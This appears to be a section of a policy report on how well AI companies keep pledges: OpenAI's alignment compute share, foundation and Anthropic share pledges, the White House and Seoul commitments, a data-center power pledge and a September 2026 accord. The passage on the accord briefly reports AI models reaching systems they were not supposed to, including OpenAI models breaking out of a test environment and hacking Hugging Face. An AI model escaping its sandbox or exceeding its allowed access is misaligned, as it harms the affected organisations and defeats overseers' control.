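OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than in this example. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 20,600 chips, which was 5 percent of the total in 2024 and 1.2 percent in 2025. A fifth of the 2025 capacity is 340,000 chips, more than 16 times as many.

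Even if the leaked figures are right, they don't prove that OpenAI has broken its promise. The team existed for less than a year. If it got 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute in that time, it got far less than an even pace would require under any of the three readings, but OpenAI had not promised an even pace. In the example, the company has 2,700 units in the fourth year. It could give alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, almost nothing for three years and still supply all 80 unit-years of the second reading with 3 percent of the fourth year's compute.

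OpenAI disbanded the team it had called its chief bet, which makes it doubtful that this was the plan. Other teams' work may also have already exceeded the amount originally pledged, since the compute the pledge was based on is now so small compared with what OpenAI runs. The company could probably settle the question by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for alignment.

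### Later figures

Outsiders now know roughly how much some companies spend on compute in total. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year. But there is no comparable figure for the part spent on safety. In February 2026, OpenAI said that "much of" its alignment research effort went into methods that could keep pace with more capable models, but it did not say how large that effort was.

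The companies have announced other figures, mostly in dollars or shares. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI also said, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, and possibly more as the company grows, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

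| Pledge | What it covers | Date | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: $7.5 million | Independent alignment research | None reported | The fund that receives it |
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion | Health and "AI resilience", with no split between them | None reported | The foundation, and grant recipients in part |
| OpenAI Foundation: at least $1 billion of that | Resilience as "a core focus area" | Within 12 months of March 24, 2026 | The same |
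| Anthropic: 5 percent of its shares | A public benefit fund | After stockholders approve it | Stockholders |
| Anthropic: 2 percent more for each 50 percent rise in value | The same fund, at the board's discretion | None | Nobody until Anthropic announces the baseline |

The smallest pledge is the easiest to check, because the fund has its own record of what it received. It is much harder to tell how much of the foundation's $1 billion will go to AI safety, because the foundation could spend $100 million on resilience and $900 million on curing diseases and still reach the total.

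Anthropic's extra 2 percent has the same kind of problem as OpenAI's 20 percent. If the company is eventually worth $2 trillion, the fund's share will depend on the baseline and on how steps are counted. With a $1 trillion baseline and a step for every further $500 billion, the fund gets two steps and holds 9 percent. If each step instead requires a 50 percent rise over the previous one, the second comes only at $2.25 trillion, so the fund holds 7 percent. Under the same rule, a $1.5 trillion baseline would leave it with 5 percent. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told reporters it was hard to discuss something "so abstract", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

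### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and labeling AI-generated images. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. On each question, a company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole group discussed the rest.

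The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four. The study measures what companies disclosed, so a company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it. This is especially likely for security, where publishing the details can help an attacker.

Security was also where companies did worst. They had promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average score for this is 17 percent in the paper's summary but 23 percent in its detailed results, because Palantir has no points in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies made no such content and mostly got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent.

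None of the study's 30 questions is about a quantity, so it can't show whether companies keep numerical promises better than other promises. It does allow some comparison between specific and vague promises, and companies didn't do better on the specific ones. Twelve of the 16 companies got the point for "advancing AI safety research", but at most two got it for having a program to detect insider threats. Companies also did poorly on one very vague promise, with only Google and Inflection getting the point for "empowering" their trust and safety teams.

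Vague promises are also easier to score as kept. When a promise set no standard, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps, even if the company also acted against the promise's aim. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. A high score on such a promise is therefore weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

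The companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, and the second group scored 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The skeptics' argument about treaties would predict the same. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they have done to meet each commitment, partly to show whether the commitments changed what they did.

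### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which each would publish a framework for handling severe risks from its models. The frameworks were due by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. These promises were easier to check than the earlier ones because anyone could look up whether a company had published a framework.

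Many companies missed the deadline or published less than they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that month that most had not fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. In December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with published policies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, so six signatories were still not on the list ten months after the deadline. One of the six, the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it still had no official framework.

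Ten of the 16 companies, or 63 percent, met the Seoul deadline, which is somewhat better than the 53 percent average for the White House commitments. But the two groups of companies were partly different, and publishing a document is easier than securing a data center, so this is weak evidence that companies keep precise promises more often. A clearer advantage of the Seoul deadline is that it's easy to tell which companies missed it.

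It is harder to check whether companies follow their published frameworks. In their own assessments for the same survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. The institute's panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and gave none higher than a C+ overall.

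The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that rewrites its framework can truthfully say it is following the new version, so anyone counting kept promises should also record which promises have changed.

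### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to keep the cost of powering their data centers off other people's electricity bills. *What to know about Trump's AI deal* (Long and Behr, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build, provide or buy all the power they need. According to the White House, they "will pay for all power delivery infrastructure upgrades required for their data centers".

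"All" amounts to a target of 100 percent, but it is unclear which costs that percentage applies to. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation because of a new data center, which uses 60 percent of the added capacity, while homes and shops use the rest. The company could say it owes $60 million. A consumer advocate could reply that it owes the full $100 million, because the utility would not have built the substation without the data center. The pledge as reported gives no rule for choosing between the two amounts.

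The signed deal is voluntary, and the administration has no official means of enforcing it, although President Trump had said the week before that it would be mandatory. A senior White House official was not worried about enforcement, because the companies need many government approvals to build such large sites. In return for the pledge, Trump promised to issue permits for power plants within two to four weeks.

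This gives the government some leverage over the companies, though less than it seems. Long and Behr note that states, not the federal government, are mainly responsible for approving power plants. The administration also wants the data centers built, so it would be reluctant to delay one over a disputed bill. Threatening to withhold a permit is most useful before construction, but arguments over grid costs can continue for years afterwards.

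Supporters can argue that the signatories are unusually able to pay. Ryan Wiser, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, said that no earlier large electricity customers had the resources and profit margins to cover their own costs. Companies that bring their own power also reduce the risk of overloading the grid. The White House official said the pledge formalized practices the companies were already adopting. That makes compliance more likely, but it also suggests that the pledge may add little.

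State and federal lawmakers from both parties feared that the White House pledge would change little unless courts could enforce it. According to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*, Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, an industry group, doubted that companies could build power plants fast enough, especially because the administration favors gas over solar and wind, which are quicker to build.

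An existing estimate gives a starting point for measuring the pledge's effect. Michael Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists used the regional grid operator's spending plan for 2025 to estimate that customers in seven eastern states would pay at least $3.1 billion for grid expansions that serve data centers. If the pledge works, the same calculation for later plans should give a much smaller number, though not zero even if all seven signatories paid in full, because other companies are also building data centers.

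Regulators in many states already use special electricity rates for very large customers, often with contracts that make a data center pay for most of the power it planned to use, even if the center is never built. Utilities can enforce these contracts, which work like the take-or-pay clauses in compute deals. Long and Behr note that the contracts don't necessarily cover every cost to the grid, so keeping the White House pledge would sometimes require a company to pay more than its contract does.

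### The September accord

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, contains no compute share, spending figure or capability limit. Each company is to set up controls on its models and an internal team to make sure the controls work, have an outside auditor assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the text does not specify how or when anyone would deal with a breach.

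There is a reasonable case for leaving numbers out of the accord. It followed several incidents in which AI models got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach, including one in July when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company could use a quarter of its compute for safety research and still have a badly guarded test environment, so an auditor may learn more by testing the controls than by calculating a percentage.

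Supporters described the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and the text acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

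Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the FTC, the agency best placed to act on a broken public promise.

In December, the White House added dates for hiring an auditor and for a board review, which are the first part of the accord that outsiders can check. A company could meet the year-end date for the auditor just by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's board, so the public may learn only that an audit took place unless the companies publish the results.
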